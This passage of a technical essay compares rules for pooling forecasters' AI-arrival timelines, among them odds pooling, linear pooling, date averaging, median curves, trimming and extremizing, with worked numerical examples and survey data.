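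Unless everyone agrees, the odds pool is lower than the linear pool when all the probabilities are below 50% and higher when they are all above 50%. When the group is split, which pool is higher depends on who is closest to certainty. The panel's two curves cross around the end of 2044. At the end of 2036, when two of the three panelists still give later arrival more than a 50% chance, its pooled probability is 67.1% with the odds pool and 62.6% with the linear pool.

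One person has less influence on the pooled odds in a larger group. In a survey of a thousand people, a hundredfold change in one respondent's odds changes the pooled odds by less than half a percent. If 50 respondents make the same change, the pooled odds change by about a quarter.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, argue that near-certain forecasts deserve this much influence if the forecasters are calibrated. A calibrated forecaster who gives 0.1% must have strong evidence, while one who gives 50% may have none. The logarithmic pool of those two forecasts is about 3%, whereas the linear pool is about 25%. They also describe a case with three possible outcomes and two experts. Each expert has strong evidence against a different outcome and splits the remaining probability evenly between the other two. The logarithmic pool gives almost 95% to the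 outcome that neither expert has evidence against, which seems right if both know what they are talking about.

*Geometric Pooling*, by Pettigrew and Weisberg, discusses a case where this works exactly. Two people start with the same probabilities, and each learns facts that rule out some possibilities. The geometric pool of their new probabilities is what either of them would believe after learning all the facts. On a timeline, if one forecaster learned that the milestone can't arrive before 2035 and another that it can't arrive after 2060, the density log pool would be their original curve, restricted to the years between. The linear pool would leave probability on dates that one of them had ruled out.

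Timeline evidence rarely rules out dates so cleanly, and geometric pooling loses some of the information in statistical evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine two people estimating how often a coin lands heads. They start with the same beliefs, then one sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30 in a different 100. Pooling their beliefs geometrically gives the same result as seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. That matches the proportion of heads in all 200 tosses, but reflects only half as much evidence. The linear pool does worse, with one peak near 30% and another near 70%.

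The odds pool averages the forecasters' evidence instead of adding it up. This is appropriate if they all have the same evidence. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) lists repeated evidence as one of the conditions under which the rule is exact. If the forecasters start from the same prior and have independent evidence, the correct method multiplies their odds and divides out the extra copies of the prior. AI forecasters read many of the same papers and follow the same model releases, but they don't have identical information, so their case presumably falls between these two.

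The argument also fails if the confident forecaster is wrong. Mennen points out that log odds have no upper or lower limit, so one unreliable source can move their average any distance. If one forecaster gives an event a 50% chance, another gives it one in a million, and it happens, the odds pool will have given it 0.1%, compared with 25% for the linear pool.

The linear pool can also give absurd results, as in an example from a commenter on Mennen's essay. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in a hundred million, and a tenth says one in ten. The linear pool gives about one in a hundred, which would make the ticket seem well worth buying, while the odds pool gives about one in twenty million. But the case for trusting the nine depends on knowing how lotteries work, and timeline analysts have no comparable knowledge of the odds of AI arriving after 2050.

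Curve fitting makes the problem worse, as the example of the newcomer to the panel showed. The same error occurred with the real survey respondent whose stated 10% chance of a wait beyond 150 years became 0.02% on a fitted gamma curve. That error would lower the pooled probability by at most two percentage points in a linear pool of five people, but it would divide the pooled odds by about 3.5 in an odds pool of the same size.

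### Updating before or after pooling

The best-known argument for geometric pooling is that it is externally Bayesian, which means that the analyst gets the same answer whether they update on shared evidence before or after pooling. The linear pool lacks this property. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) traces the requirement to the statistician Albert Madansky. Elkin and Pettigrew motivate it with the example of a company board that is liable for a harm if it thought the harm likely enough. If the board's collective probability depends on whether an investigator pools or updates first, blaming the board looks arbitrary.

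The most basic evidence about a timeline is that the milestone hasn't arrived yet. If it still hasn't arrived by the end of 2040, the panelists' updated probabilities of arrival after 2050 are 36.8%, 60.7% and 90.5%.

| Rule | Pool in 2026, then update | Update in 2040, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 73.1% | 62.6% |
| Odds pool | 62.3% | 67.1% |
| Density log pool | 58.7% | 58.7% |

Only the density log pool passes this test. Learning that AI has not arrived by 2040 sets each forecast's density to zero before that date and multiplies the rest by a constant, and rescaling the pooled density removes these constants. The odds pool errs in the opposite direction from the linear pool.

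This is easy to miss because many writers call averaging log odds externally Bayesian without mentioning the condition that the evidence shift everyone's odds by the same factor. Here the factors differ, because "by 2050" covers both the years before 2040, which the evidence rules out, and the 2040s, which it doesn't. The fast forecaster had put most of the probability of arrival by 2050 on the years before 2040, so that forecaster's odds of late arrival rise almost sixfold, while the slow forecaster's rise by a factor of only 2.6. *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* explains that, in general, once an analyst merges several outcomes into one, the size of an update depends on how probable each outcome was beforehand.

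*Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains that a logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian with any weights if the evidence only rules possibilities out. If the evidence makes some dates more likely and others less, the weights have to add up to 1, as they do when each of $n$ forecasters gets $1/n$. The paper also cites a converse, that the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian rule if the pooled density at each date depends only on that date and the densities forecasters gave it.

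Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that external Bayesianity is always desirable. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally good judges of horses, but Daniel thought it very likely that a horse named Sugar had won yesterday's race, and Fang thought it very unlikely. When they learn that Sugar won, Daniel has shown better judgment and should arguably get more weight from then on, but external Bayesianity keeps the weights unchanged.

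Waiting for AI is a similar case. As years pass without its arrival, the linear pool, if updated after pooling, shifts weight to the slow panelist, while the density log pool keeps the weights fixed. Anyone who thinks a long wait should make us trust the slower forecasters more has a good reason to reject the density log pool, despite its tidy updating. The case for fixed weights is stronger if the wait, which concerns only one milestone, is weak evidence of the forecasters' general skill.

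### Zeros, "never" and winsorizing

If one forecaster gives exactly 0% to arrival after 2050, their odds are zero, so the product of everyone's odds is zero and the odds pool gives 0%, even if everyone else gives a high probability below 100%. Similarly, if one forecaster says exactly 100% and nobody says 0%, the pool gives 100%. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the veto effect. If one forecaster says 0% and another says 100%, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and Tammet and colleagues note that any number a program returns then is just a convention.

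In the density log pool, any forecaster can veto a date by giving it zero probability. Of the two earlier forecasters, A spread the probability of arrival evenly from the end of 2030 to the end of 2050, and B spread it evenly from the end of 2040 to the end of 2100. The only years that both consider possible are 2041 to 2050, so the pool puts all of its probability there, although A had given those ten years 50% and B had given them one chance in six. If the two ranges hadn't overlapped, there would be no pooled curve.

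A single forecaster can also veto "never" in the density log pool, which gives it zero probability if any forecaster does. The odds pool's late-arrival probability falls toward zero more gradually, because that forecaster's own late-arrival probability falls toward zero and pulls it down. When the slow panelist alone gives 30% to "never", the odds pool's late-arrival probability at the end of 2226 is 0.004%, compared with the linear pool's 13.2%.

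If everyone gives "never" some probability, a floor remains, but it depends heavily on the smallest answer. With answers of 1%, 10% and 30% from the fast, middle and slow panelists, the odds pool's floor is 7.3%. If the fast panelist says 0.01% instead of 1%, it drops to 1.7%. The linear pool's floor barely changes, from 13.7% to 13.3%. (With the original three answers the density log pool gives "never" 10.2%, more than the odds pool does. It divides the dated arrivals as finely as possible, and they lose weight to disagreement, but "never" is a single outcome and can't be divided.)

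Survey respondents often round, and 0% may mean "under 1%" or "I don't take this seriously". Analysts therefore usually need to adjust extreme answers before averaging odds. One method is *winsorizing*, which replaces every answer beyond a limit with the limit. With limits of 1% and 99%, 0% becomes 1% and 100% becomes 99%.

This removes the veto, but the result then depends heavily on the limit. Suppose the five forecasters give 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 80%.

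| Lower limit | Odds pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.5% | 23.2% |
| 0.1% | 8.2% | 23.0% |
| 0.01% | 5.4% | 23.0% |
| 0.0001% | 2.2% | 23.0% |
| None | 0% | 23.0% |

The analyst can't determine from the five answers alone which row to use. The choice should reflect how confident a forecaster could reasonably be about the question and how finely respondents distinguish small probabilities. A limit of 1% is easy to defend if most people answered in whole percentages, but it would be a poor choice if some had good reasons for saying one in ten thousand, because it would discard the information that the odds pool is supposed to preserve.

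The analyst also has to decide whether to winsorize the answers people gave or the curves fitted to them. On the panel, applying the 1% limit to every year of the curves raises the odds pool's probability of arrival after 2100 from 2.4% to 5.8%, and its probability of arrival after 2226 from 0.0024% to 2.5%. Eventually all three curves reach the limit, and the pool keeps a 1% chance of later arrival forever, although no panelist gave any probability to "never". Winsorizing the answers before fitting the curves avoids this floor, but the fitted curves can still fall to tiny values in years nobody was asked about.

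## Averaging the dates and taking the median

The linear pool and the odds pool both combine the probabilities that forecasters give for a year. *Date averaging*, the horizontal averaging of the earlier two-curve example, combines the years in which they reach a given probability. If forecaster $i$'s curve reaches probability $p$ after $Q_i(p)$ years, the pooled curve reaches it after

$$Q_{\text{pool}}(p) = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i(p)$$

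years. Date averaging also goes by the name Vincentization, after a biologist whose 1912 paper Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, cite as its origin.

Date averaging is convenient when a survey asks for years. If respondents give the years in which their probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, the analyst can average the answers at each level without fitting any curves. Cooke (2022) says in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* that people often use it for this reason.

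With a constant hazard $h$, the arrival curve reaches probability $p$ after $-\ln(1-p)/h$ years. The three panelists therefore reach 50% after 6.9, 13.9 and 69.3 years, which average 30.0, so the pooled median falls around the end of 2056. For any $p$, each panelist's wait is their mean wait (10, 20 or 100 years) times $-\ln(1-p)$, so the pooled curve is an exponential with the average of the three mean waits, 43.3 years. It gives a 57.5% probability of arrival after 2050, compared with 39.3% in the linear pool.

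The panel's density log pool is also exponential, but it averages the hazards rather than the waits, which gives a mean wait of less than 19 years. The mean is this short because the fast forecaster contributes 0.10 of the total hazard of 0.16, whereas the slow forecaster contributes 100 of the 130 total years when the waits are averaged.

### Same mean, smaller variance

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, prove that date averaging gives the same mean date as the linear pool but a smaller variance. The proof is short. A curve's mean date is the average of its quantiles over all probabilities from 0 to 1, and it makes no difference whether the analyst averages across forecasters before or after averaging across probabilities. For the variance, what matters is the squared dates. At any given probability, the square of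 the forecasters' average date is smaller than the average of their squared dates, unless they all give the same date. The shortfall is the variance of their dates at that probability, so

$$\sigma^2_{\text{linear}} - \sigma^2_{\text{date}} = \int_0^1 \text{Var}_i\bigl(Q_i(p)\bigr)\,dp$$

For the panel, the linear pool's variance is 5,122 and the date average's is 1,878. The standard deviation falls from 72 years to 43.

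Cooke breaks this reduction into two steps. Date averaging leaves out the variance of the forecasters' mean dates, which removes 1,622 on the panel. It also averages the widths of their curves, and the square of an average width is smaller than the average of the squares. This removes another 1,622. (The two amounts match only because an exponential curve's standard deviation equals its mean.)

If the slow panelist moves every date 50 years later, the date average moves 16.7 years later but keeps its standard deviation of 43 years, while the linear pool's standard deviation rises from 72 years to 87.

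The linear pool of calibrated forecasters is too wide, so there is some room to narrow it. Krüger gives conditions under which date averaging produces a more confident forecast than the linear pool without being overconfident. In an earlier example, two forecasters each knew one of the two quantities that add up to the arrival date. If both quantities follow bell curves, the arrival date falls in the latest 10% of the date-averaged distribution 3.5% of the time, compared with 2% for the linear pool. Date averaging therefore still overstates the probability of such a late arrival almost threefold. If the forecasters are overconfident, the narrower curve can easily be the worse one. Tests on past economic forecasts and expert judgments have given mixed results on which rule is more accurate.

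When there is no track record to compare the rules, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, recommend choosing between them according to what the disagreement among forecasts means. The linear pool treats each forecast as a possible future and keeps the differences between them. Date averaging treats each forecast as a noisy copy of one underlying distribution, so errors in opposite directions cancel. The second view might suit forecasters who share a model of AI progress and make small mistakes in applying it. It is harder to defend for the panel, where the fast and slow forecasters' medians are 62 years apart.

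Cooke thinks date averaging is better suited to interpolation. In his example, experts have estimated the spread of a pollution plume 10 and 20 kilometers downwind, and the analyst wants an estimate at 15. A mixture of the two estimates can come out wider than the estimate at 20 kilometers, which makes no sense, while averaging the quantiles gives a reasonable answer. An analyst could likewise average the dates from one forecaster's curves for two AI milestones to get a rough curve for a milestone halfway between them.

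### Curves of the same shape

Three exponential curves averaged to another exponential because they belong to one *location-scale family*. In such a family, shifting and stretching the time axis turns any curve into any other. Bell curves are the most familiar example. Each member's quantiles have the form

$$Q_i(p) = \theta_i + \sigma_i L(p)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the shift, $\sigma_i$ is the stretch, and $L(p)$ is the same for the whole family. The average of these quantiles is the average shift plus the average stretch times $L(p)$, which is again a member. Howerton and colleagues give an example with two bell curves, one with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the other with 120 and 5. The average is a bell curve with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 7.5.

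A location-scale family is a set of distributions that differ only in position and width. Fakoor and colleagues report older theorems showing that these are the only families that date averaging always preserves, and that date averaging is the only rule of its kind that preserves all of them. The gamma curves that earlier analysts fitted to the AI researcher survey also differ in shape, so the date average of two of them is not generally a gamma curve.

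Averaging the dates preserves the shape of the individual forecasts, which is an advantage only if that shape is right. Fakoor and colleagues point out that if everyone uses a bell curve merely as a working assumption, the pooled forecast will keep that assumption. The date average likewise keeps the panel's assumption of a constant hazard, so its hazard stays at 0.023 forever, whereas the linear pool's hazard falls as the years pass without arrival.

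### A narrower curve with more probability after 2050

On the panel, as in the two-curve example, date averaging gives a narrower curve than the linear pool but leaves more probability after 2050 (57.5% against 39.3%) and after 2100 (18.1% against 16.7%). The two curves cross around the end of 2107, when both leave about a 15% probability of later arrival. By the end of 2226, that probability is 1.0% under date averaging and 4.5% under the linear pool.

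The curves have to cross because the area under a late-arrival curve equals the mean wait, which is 43.3 years for both pools. If the date average's curve is higher for the first 81 years, it must be lower at some point afterwards.

The linear pool and date averaging both give a mean date in 2070, but date averaging gives a narrower curve. The linear pool puts a lot of probability on the next decade and balances it with a small chance of waiting centuries. Date averaging moves probability from both ends toward the middle. For the panel, much of the middle lies after 2050, so some of the early probability moves past that date.

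The effect reverses when the forecasts are earlier. If all three panelists multiply their hazards by five, the mean wait falls to 8.7 years and the curves cross in early 2043. Date averaging then gives a 6.3% probability of arrival after 2050, compared with 10.1% from the linear pool. So an analyst can't tell whether date averaging will raise or lower the late-arrival probability without knowing roughly where 2050 falls on the pooled curve.

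Averaging the dates has a more predictable effect on the far tail. Fakoor and colleagues show that the date average's density at each probability level is the harmonic mean of the forecasters' densities at that level. A harmonic mean stays close to the smallest number. In Cooke's example, 0.01 and 0.99 have an ordinary average of 0.5, a geometric mean of 0.099 and a harmonic mean of 0.0198. Fakoor and colleagues also prove that, with two forecasters, the linear pool's density shrinks at the same rate as the thicker tail, while the date average's density shrinks faster and eventually becomes negligible by comparison.

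The proof assumes that the logarithm of the thicker-tailed density never curves upward, which holds for exponentials. On the panel, the date average's late-arrival probability halves every 30 years, compared with 69 years for the slow forecaster. But if the late-arrival probabilities fall as powers of time, as on log-logistic curves, the latest forecaster's dates eventually far exceed everyone else's and largely determine the average. The date average's late-arrival probability then falls at the same power of time as that forecaster's, as the linear pool's does.

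### Dates have no upper limit

One forecaster has only a limited effect on the linear pool, but can make the average date as late as they like by giving a late enough date. If 99 people expect to wait 30 years and one expects to wait a million, the average wait is about 10,000 years.

This happened in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. In the raw answers, which Adamczewski reports, the median time until a 90% probability of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 50 years, and the mean was 457,000 years. For the automation of all occupations, even the answers for a 10% probability had a median of 40 years and a mean of 508,000. Adamczewski concluded that averaging the years would put any probability of arrival "essentially infinitely many years away".

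A "never" answer is worse because it gives no date to average. If the analyst treats it as an infinitely late date, the pooled date is infinite too. Suppose the slow panelist gives 30% to "never" and the other two give it none. The pooled probability of "never" is then 30% with date averaging, compared with 10% in the linear pool. The slow panelist's change also raises the date average's probability of arrival after 2050 from 57.5% to 68.2%.

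An older survey shows what happens when the dates have a limit. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the answers of 170 people who were asked in 2012 and 2013 about a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They gave the years in which the probability of such a machine would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They could pick any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never".

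| Probability reached | Median year | Mean year | Standard deviation | "Never" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 59 years | 2 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 153 years | 7 |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 396 years | 28 |

The mean is 14 years later than the median at the 10% level and 108 years later at the 90% level. Müller and Bostrom explain that outliers could only be late, since nobody could choose a year before 2012. At the 90% level, one respondent who picks 5000 instead of 2075 makes the mean about 21 years later. The form capped answers at 5000, a kind of winsorizing, and a cap of 3000 or 10,000 could have produced a different mean from the same opinions.

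Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of the averages. So the mean of 2183, late as it is, excludes the 16.5% of respondents with the latest view of all. The three means also come from slightly different groups, because only two people dropped out at 10% and 28 did at 90%, and a curve drawn through them isn't the date average of any one set of forecasters. A median could have kept these people by counting "never" as later than every date. The 90% median would then have been at about the 60th percentile of the dated answers, which is still an ordinary year. (The survey predates today's language models by years and is useful here for its arithmetic, not as a guide to what experts now think.)

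One possible fix is to take the geometric mean of the waiting times. With 99 answers of 30 years and one of a million years, it gives 33 years. For the panel, it gives another exponential curve, with a mean wait of 27.1 years and a 41.3% probability of arrival after 2050. But an answer of "never" still makes the result infinite, and an answer of zero years makes it zero. Adamczewski rejected this option because it has much the same problems as averaging odds.

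The result of averaging dates depends on how the analyst measures time. Averaging the panel's years gives a 57.5% probability of late arrival, while averaging the logarithms of the same years gives 41.3%. The linear pool gives 39.3% on either scale.

### The median curve

The *median curve* takes the middle forecaster's probability at each year. The three panelists' arrival curves never cross after the start, so the median curve is the same person's forecast throughout. In larger groups the curves usually cross, so the median comes from different forecasters in different years.

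| End of year | Linear pool | Odds pool | Density log pool | Date averaging | Median curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 39.3% | 35.1% | 27.8% | 57.5% | 30.1% |
| 2100 | 16.7% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 18.1% | 2.5% |
| 2226 | 4.5% | 0.0024% | 0.0023% | 1.0% | 0.0045% |

The analyst could also take the median of the forecasters' dates at each probability. Adamczewski chose the median for the researcher survey because taking the median date at each probability gives the same curve as taking the median probability at each date, though he wrote that he had no proof and invited readers to send one. Hora and colleagues (2013), in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, had already shown that the two methods are equivalent under certain conditions.

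The proof is short when the number of forecasters is odd and their curves rise without flat stretches or jumps. For any probability $p$, let $m$ be the median of the years in which the forecasters reach it. Counting the middle forecaster, more than half reach $p$ by year $m$, so they give a probability of at least $p$ at $m$. More than half also reach $p$ in year $m$ or later, so they give a probability of at most $p$ at $m$. The median probability at $m$ must therefore equal $p$. Taylor and Meng extend the result to medians taken along any downward-sloping line.

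With an even number of forecasters, the median is usually the average of the middle two. Averaging their probabilities gives a different curve from averaging their dates. With only two forecasters, the median is the same as the mean, so the combined late-arrival probability for forecasters A and B from the earlier example is again either 41.7% or 62.5%, depending on which is averaged. In a survey of hundreds of people, the middle two are normally so close that the choice hardly matters.

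Unlike the average date, the median doesn't depend on whether the analyst measures time in years or in logarithms of years, because changing the scale leaves the forecasters in the same order. The median can also include answers of "never" by ranking them as the latest.

Hora and colleagues also find that the median curve is better calibrated than the linear pool if the forecasters are calibrated and independent. With three such forecasters, the outcome's percentile on the median curve is the median of its percentiles on the three individual curves. The outcome falls in the last 10% of the median curve 2.8% of the time, and in the last 10% of the linear pool 0.45% of the time. Both curves are too wide, especially the linear pool. AI forecasters aren't independent, so these figures probably exaggerate the difference.

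### What the median leaves out

The median takes its value from the middle forecast and uses the others only for their order. If the slow panelist went from a 78.7% probability of arrival after 2050 to certainty that AI will never arrive, the median curve wouldn't move. It also wouldn't move if the fast panelist became certain of arrival next year.

Taking the median protects the result from careless answers, million-year waits and badly fitted curves. It also removes any late tail that only a minority believes in. Suppose 55 of 100 forecasters share the fast panelist's curve and 45 are certain that the milestone will never arrive. The median matches the fast panelist's curve, with a 9.1% probability that the milestone hasn't arrived by 2050 and 0.06% that it hasn't by 2100. The linear pool gives 50% and 45%. If six of the 55 switch to "never", the median for 2050 jumps from 9.1% to 100%,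 while the linear pool rises to 55%. The median is stable when many forecasts are near the middle, but it can jump when forecasters split into two camps with nobody between them.

The probability of "never" behaves the same way. If the three panelists give it 1%, 10% and 30%, the median curve levels off at 90%, leaving 10% for "never". If only the slow panelist gives it any probability, the median curve reaches 100%, leaving 0% for "never".

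The median can also make late arrival look more likely. This happens in years by which most forecasters expect the milestone not to have arrived, but a few confident early forecasts pull the average down. If the middle panelist's hazard is 0.02 instead of 0.05, the probability of arrival after 2050 is 61.9% under the median and 49.9% under the linear pool. For arrival after 2100, the median is 22.8%, slightly below the linear pool's 23.5%, because most of the panel expects the milestone by then and the slow forecaster raises the average.

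### Trimming and averaging at an angle

A *trimmed mean* is a compromise between the mean and the median. The analyst drops the same number of forecasts from each end and averages the rest. Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl (2014), in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, propose it to correct linear pools that are too wide because the forecasters differ so much.

The five forecasters from earlier gave arrival after 2050 probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 80%, which have a mean of 23.4%. Dropping the highest and lowest reduces the mean to 11.7%, and dropping two from each end leaves the median, 10%. The analyst can rank the forecasters once, by their mean dates, or again at each year. With the second method, a forecaster may drop out of the pool for one decade and return for another. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub* describes a trimmed pool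 of this second kind, which left out the two outermost values at each point.

Trimming reduces the influence of a late minority, and removes it completely if the minority is small enough. In the earlier group of 99 fast forecasters and one slow one, dropping one forecast from each end cuts the probability of arrival after 2100 from 0.54% to 0.06%. Trimming can also make it possible to average dates when some people answer "never", but only by dropping all of those answers. At the 90% level of Müller and Bostrom's survey, that would remove at least 28 answers from the late end and, to keep the trimming balanced, another 28 from the early end, about a third of the sample in total.

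The analyst can also trim from the inside by dropping the middle forecasts. Howerton and colleagues explain that this widens the pooled distribution, which helps when forecasters are overconfident and bunched together. For the five forecasters, dropping the middle answer of 10% raises the mean to 26.8%.

Taylor and Meng's *angular averaging* is a compromise between averaging probabilities and averaging dates. The analyst draws a downward-sloping line across the arrival curves and averages the dates and probabilities of the points where it meets them. Sliding the line across the curves traces out the pooled curve. A vertical line gives the linear pool, and a horizontal one gives date averaging. Taylor and Meng prove that the mean date is the same at every angle and that the variance is always lower than the linear pool's. A sloping line also meets each curve exactly once, even if the curve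 levels off below 100%, so the method still works when forecasters give some probability to "never". The pooled curve then levels off at the average of the forecasters' levels, as it does in the linear pool.

The result doesn't have to lie between the two rules it combines. On the panel, lines that drop one percentage point per year give a 46.3% probability of arrival after 2050, which is between the linear pool's 39.3% and the date average's 57.5%. But for arrival after 2100 they give 14.0%, less than either. (Taylor and Meng show that the variance does lie in between if the forecasters' curves are symmetric, single-peaked and identical apart from their location, which isn't true here.)

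*Radial averaging* lets the slope change along the curve. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, draw the lines as rays from one or more fixed points, so an analyst can average dates in one part of the curve and probabilities in another. For an AI timeline, averaging dates in the early part of the curve and probabilities in the late part would preserve a minority's late tail without letting a few extreme dates dominate the average. With two fixed points, the pooled curve can be narrower than the date average or wider than the linear pool.

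The analyst has to choose the angle or the fixed points. Taylor and Meng estimated the angle from past forecasts and outcomes, including 84 weeks of forecasts of Covid deaths, and Yu and colleagues also tested their method on Covid deaths. No such record exists for the arrival of transformative AI, so an analyst who uses either method on a timeline must take the settings from another field or choose them by judgment. The number of forecasts to trim must be chosen the same way.

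## Extremizing the pooled forecast

If every forecaster gives the same probability for a year, the linear pool, the odds pool and the median curve all return that probability. This can be too cautious. Three forecasters who each reach 70% for different reasons have more evidence between them than any one of them has, and someone who knew all of it would usually be surer than 70%. *Extremizing* tries to correct for this by pushing the pooled probability away from 50%. The usual method raises the pooled odds to a power $d$ greater than 1:

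$$O_{\text{ext}}(t) = O_{\text{pool}}(t)^{\,d}, \qquad S_{\text{ext}}(t) = \frac{O_{\text{ext}}(t)}{1+O_{\text{ext}}(t)}$$

With $d = 2$, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%, and one of 30% becomes 16%.

### Separate pieces of evidence

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, use two coins to show that the right pooled forecast depends on whether the forecasters share evidence. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see a flip land heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so each forecaster gives a probability of 2/3 that it was drawn. The analyst receives the same two forecasts whether the forecasters saw the same flip or different flips. If they saw the same flip, the right pooled forecast is also 2/3. If they saw different flips, it is 4/5, because two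 heads in a row are four times as likely with the two-headed coin.

The right power is 1 if the forecasters saw the same flip and 2 if they saw different ones. For $n$ forecasters who start from even odds and whose evidence is independent given the outcome, the right power is $n$, which multiplies their odds together. Ten such forecasters who each say 60% would justify a forecast of 98%. Baron and colleagues (2014) made this argument with a group that all said 60%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) quotes the argument and calls it the main justification for extremizing.

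Separate observations don't always justify a power as high as $n$. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, describe a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two forecasters who have each seen a different flip land heads should each give the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. Someone who has seen both flips should give it 3/4. That raises the odds from 2 to 3, a power of about 1.6 rather than 2, because two flips still leave a lot of doubt about the coin.

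### Which pool to extremize

Baron and colleagues applied the power to the linear pool. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) applied it to the odds pool, with $d$ as the only number to estimate. In the paper's test on more than 1,300 experts' forecasts of 69 geopolitical events, this method beat several common pooling rules.

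A related correction, the *beta-transformed linear pool*, averages the arrival curves and then passes the result through the cumulative curve of a beta distribution with adjustable parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Setting both to 1 gives the linear pool. If they are equal and above 1, the transformation pushes probabilities away from 50%. Unequal values can also move the median.

Gneiting and Ranjan simulated three calibrated forecasters who shared one piece of information and each had another of their own. The linear pool was too wide, as their theorem implies. The best-fitting beta transformation, with parameters of 1.49 and 1.44, removed nearly all the excess width.

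Lichtendahl and colleagues report that the power and beta transformations are almost identical when fitted to the same data, and that a power of 2.5 is hard to tell apart from a beta transformation with both parameters at 5. The two are close in the middle of the range but differ in the tail, where the power transformation turns a late-arrival probability of 10% into 0.41% and the beta transformation turns it into 0.09%. If both formulas fit the data about equally well, the probability of a very late arrival could therefore be uncertain by a factor of more than four.

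### Where the factor of 1.73 comes from

Neyman and Roughgarden looked for an amount of extremizing that would work reasonably well when the analyst doesn't know how much evidence the forecasters share. In their setting, each of $k$ experts has some private information and estimates an unknown quantity. The analyst knows these estimates and the prior $p_0$, which is the estimate that anyone would make without private information. The analyst takes the average estimate $\bar p$ and moves it away from the prior:

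$$p_{\text{ext}} = p_0 + d\,(\bar p - p_0)$$

They judge the rule by its worst-case score. The score is the rule's reduction in squared error compared with the prior, as a fraction of the reduction possible for someone who knew everything the experts knew.

No rule can guarantee any improvement without some restriction on the evidence. Suppose two experts each see one of two random bits, and the question is whether the bits differ. Both say 50%, although together they know the answer. One could exclude such cases by assuming *weak substitutes*, meaning that knowing more never makes a new piece of evidence more helpful.

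Neyman and Roughgarden show that this assumption isn't enough. In their example, experts can work out a secret only if enough of them combine their information, and the number needed is chosen at random. On average, each additional expert helps equally, so the assumption holds. But in most cases every expert reports the prior, and no pooling rule can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the possible improvement, which picking one expert at random already guarantees.

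They therefore use a stronger condition, *projective substitutes*. It says that when one group of experts predicts what another group believes, giving both groups the same additional evidence never makes the prediction less accurate on average. For three experts, a plain average then guarantees at least 52% of the possible improvement, and extremizing guarantees about 60%.

The proof weighs two possibilities. If the experts disagree a lot, some of their errors cancel when the analyst averages the estimates. If they mostly agree, projective substitutes implies that each of them is already fairly accurate. For a large group, the guaranteed share is approximately

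$$\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{8u^3}{(1+u^2)^2}, \qquad d = \frac{4u}{1+u^2}$$

where $u$ is an adjustable number in the proof's lower limit on disagreement. The guarantee is greatest when $u = \sqrt 3$, which gives $d = \sqrt 3$, or about 1.73. The best factor is lower for small groups, at 1.29 for two experts and 1.42 for three.

The best extremizing factor $d$ depends on how much evidence the experts share. It is 1 if they all have the same evidence, and can be as high as $k$, the number of experts, if each has an independent part of the answer. A compromise that protects equally against just these two cases is $2k/(k+1)$, which approaches 2 as $k$ grows.

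The theorem applies to averages of estimates, not odds, so using 1.73 as a power on pooled odds is only an analogy. The original formula works poorly for small probabilities. With a prior of 50% and the three-expert factor of 1.42, it lowers the panel's linearly pooled probability of arrival after 2050 from 39.3% to 34.8%, but it lowers the probability of arrival after 2226 from 4.5% to minus 14%. Raising odds to a power always gives a valid probability, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover this method.

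### Effect on the arrival curve

Extremizing every year of an arrival curve leaves the median year unchanged, because odds of 1 raised to any power are still 1. For the panel's odds pool, the median year is 2043. The curve becomes $d$ times as steep in that year, so with $d = 1.73$ the probability of arrival rises by 4.0 percentage points a year instead of 2.3.

| Late-arrival probability at end of year | Odds pool | $d = 1.42$ | $d = 1.73$ | $d = 3$ |
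|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 67.1% | 73.4% | 77.5% | 89.5% |
| 2050 | 35.1% | 29.5% | 25.7% | 13.7% |
| 2100 | 2.4% | 0.50% | 0.16% | 0.0014% |

Extremizing makes both early and late arrival less likely. With $d = 1.73$, the probability of arrival by the end of 2036 falls from 32.9% to 22.5%, and the gap between the 10% and 90% quantiles narrows from 45 years (2029 to 2074) to 27 years (2033 to 2060).

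The proportional change is much larger in the far tail. The odds pool's late-arrival odds eventually fall like $e^{-\bar h t}$, where $\bar h$ is the average hazard. Extremizing multiplies this decay rate by $d$, so the odds fall like $e^{-d\bar h t}$. For the panel, the late-arrival probability then halves every 7.5 years instead of every 13, and by the end of 2226 it is about one in 95 million instead of one in 41,000. If the tail falls as a power of time, extremizing multiplies the exponent by $d$.

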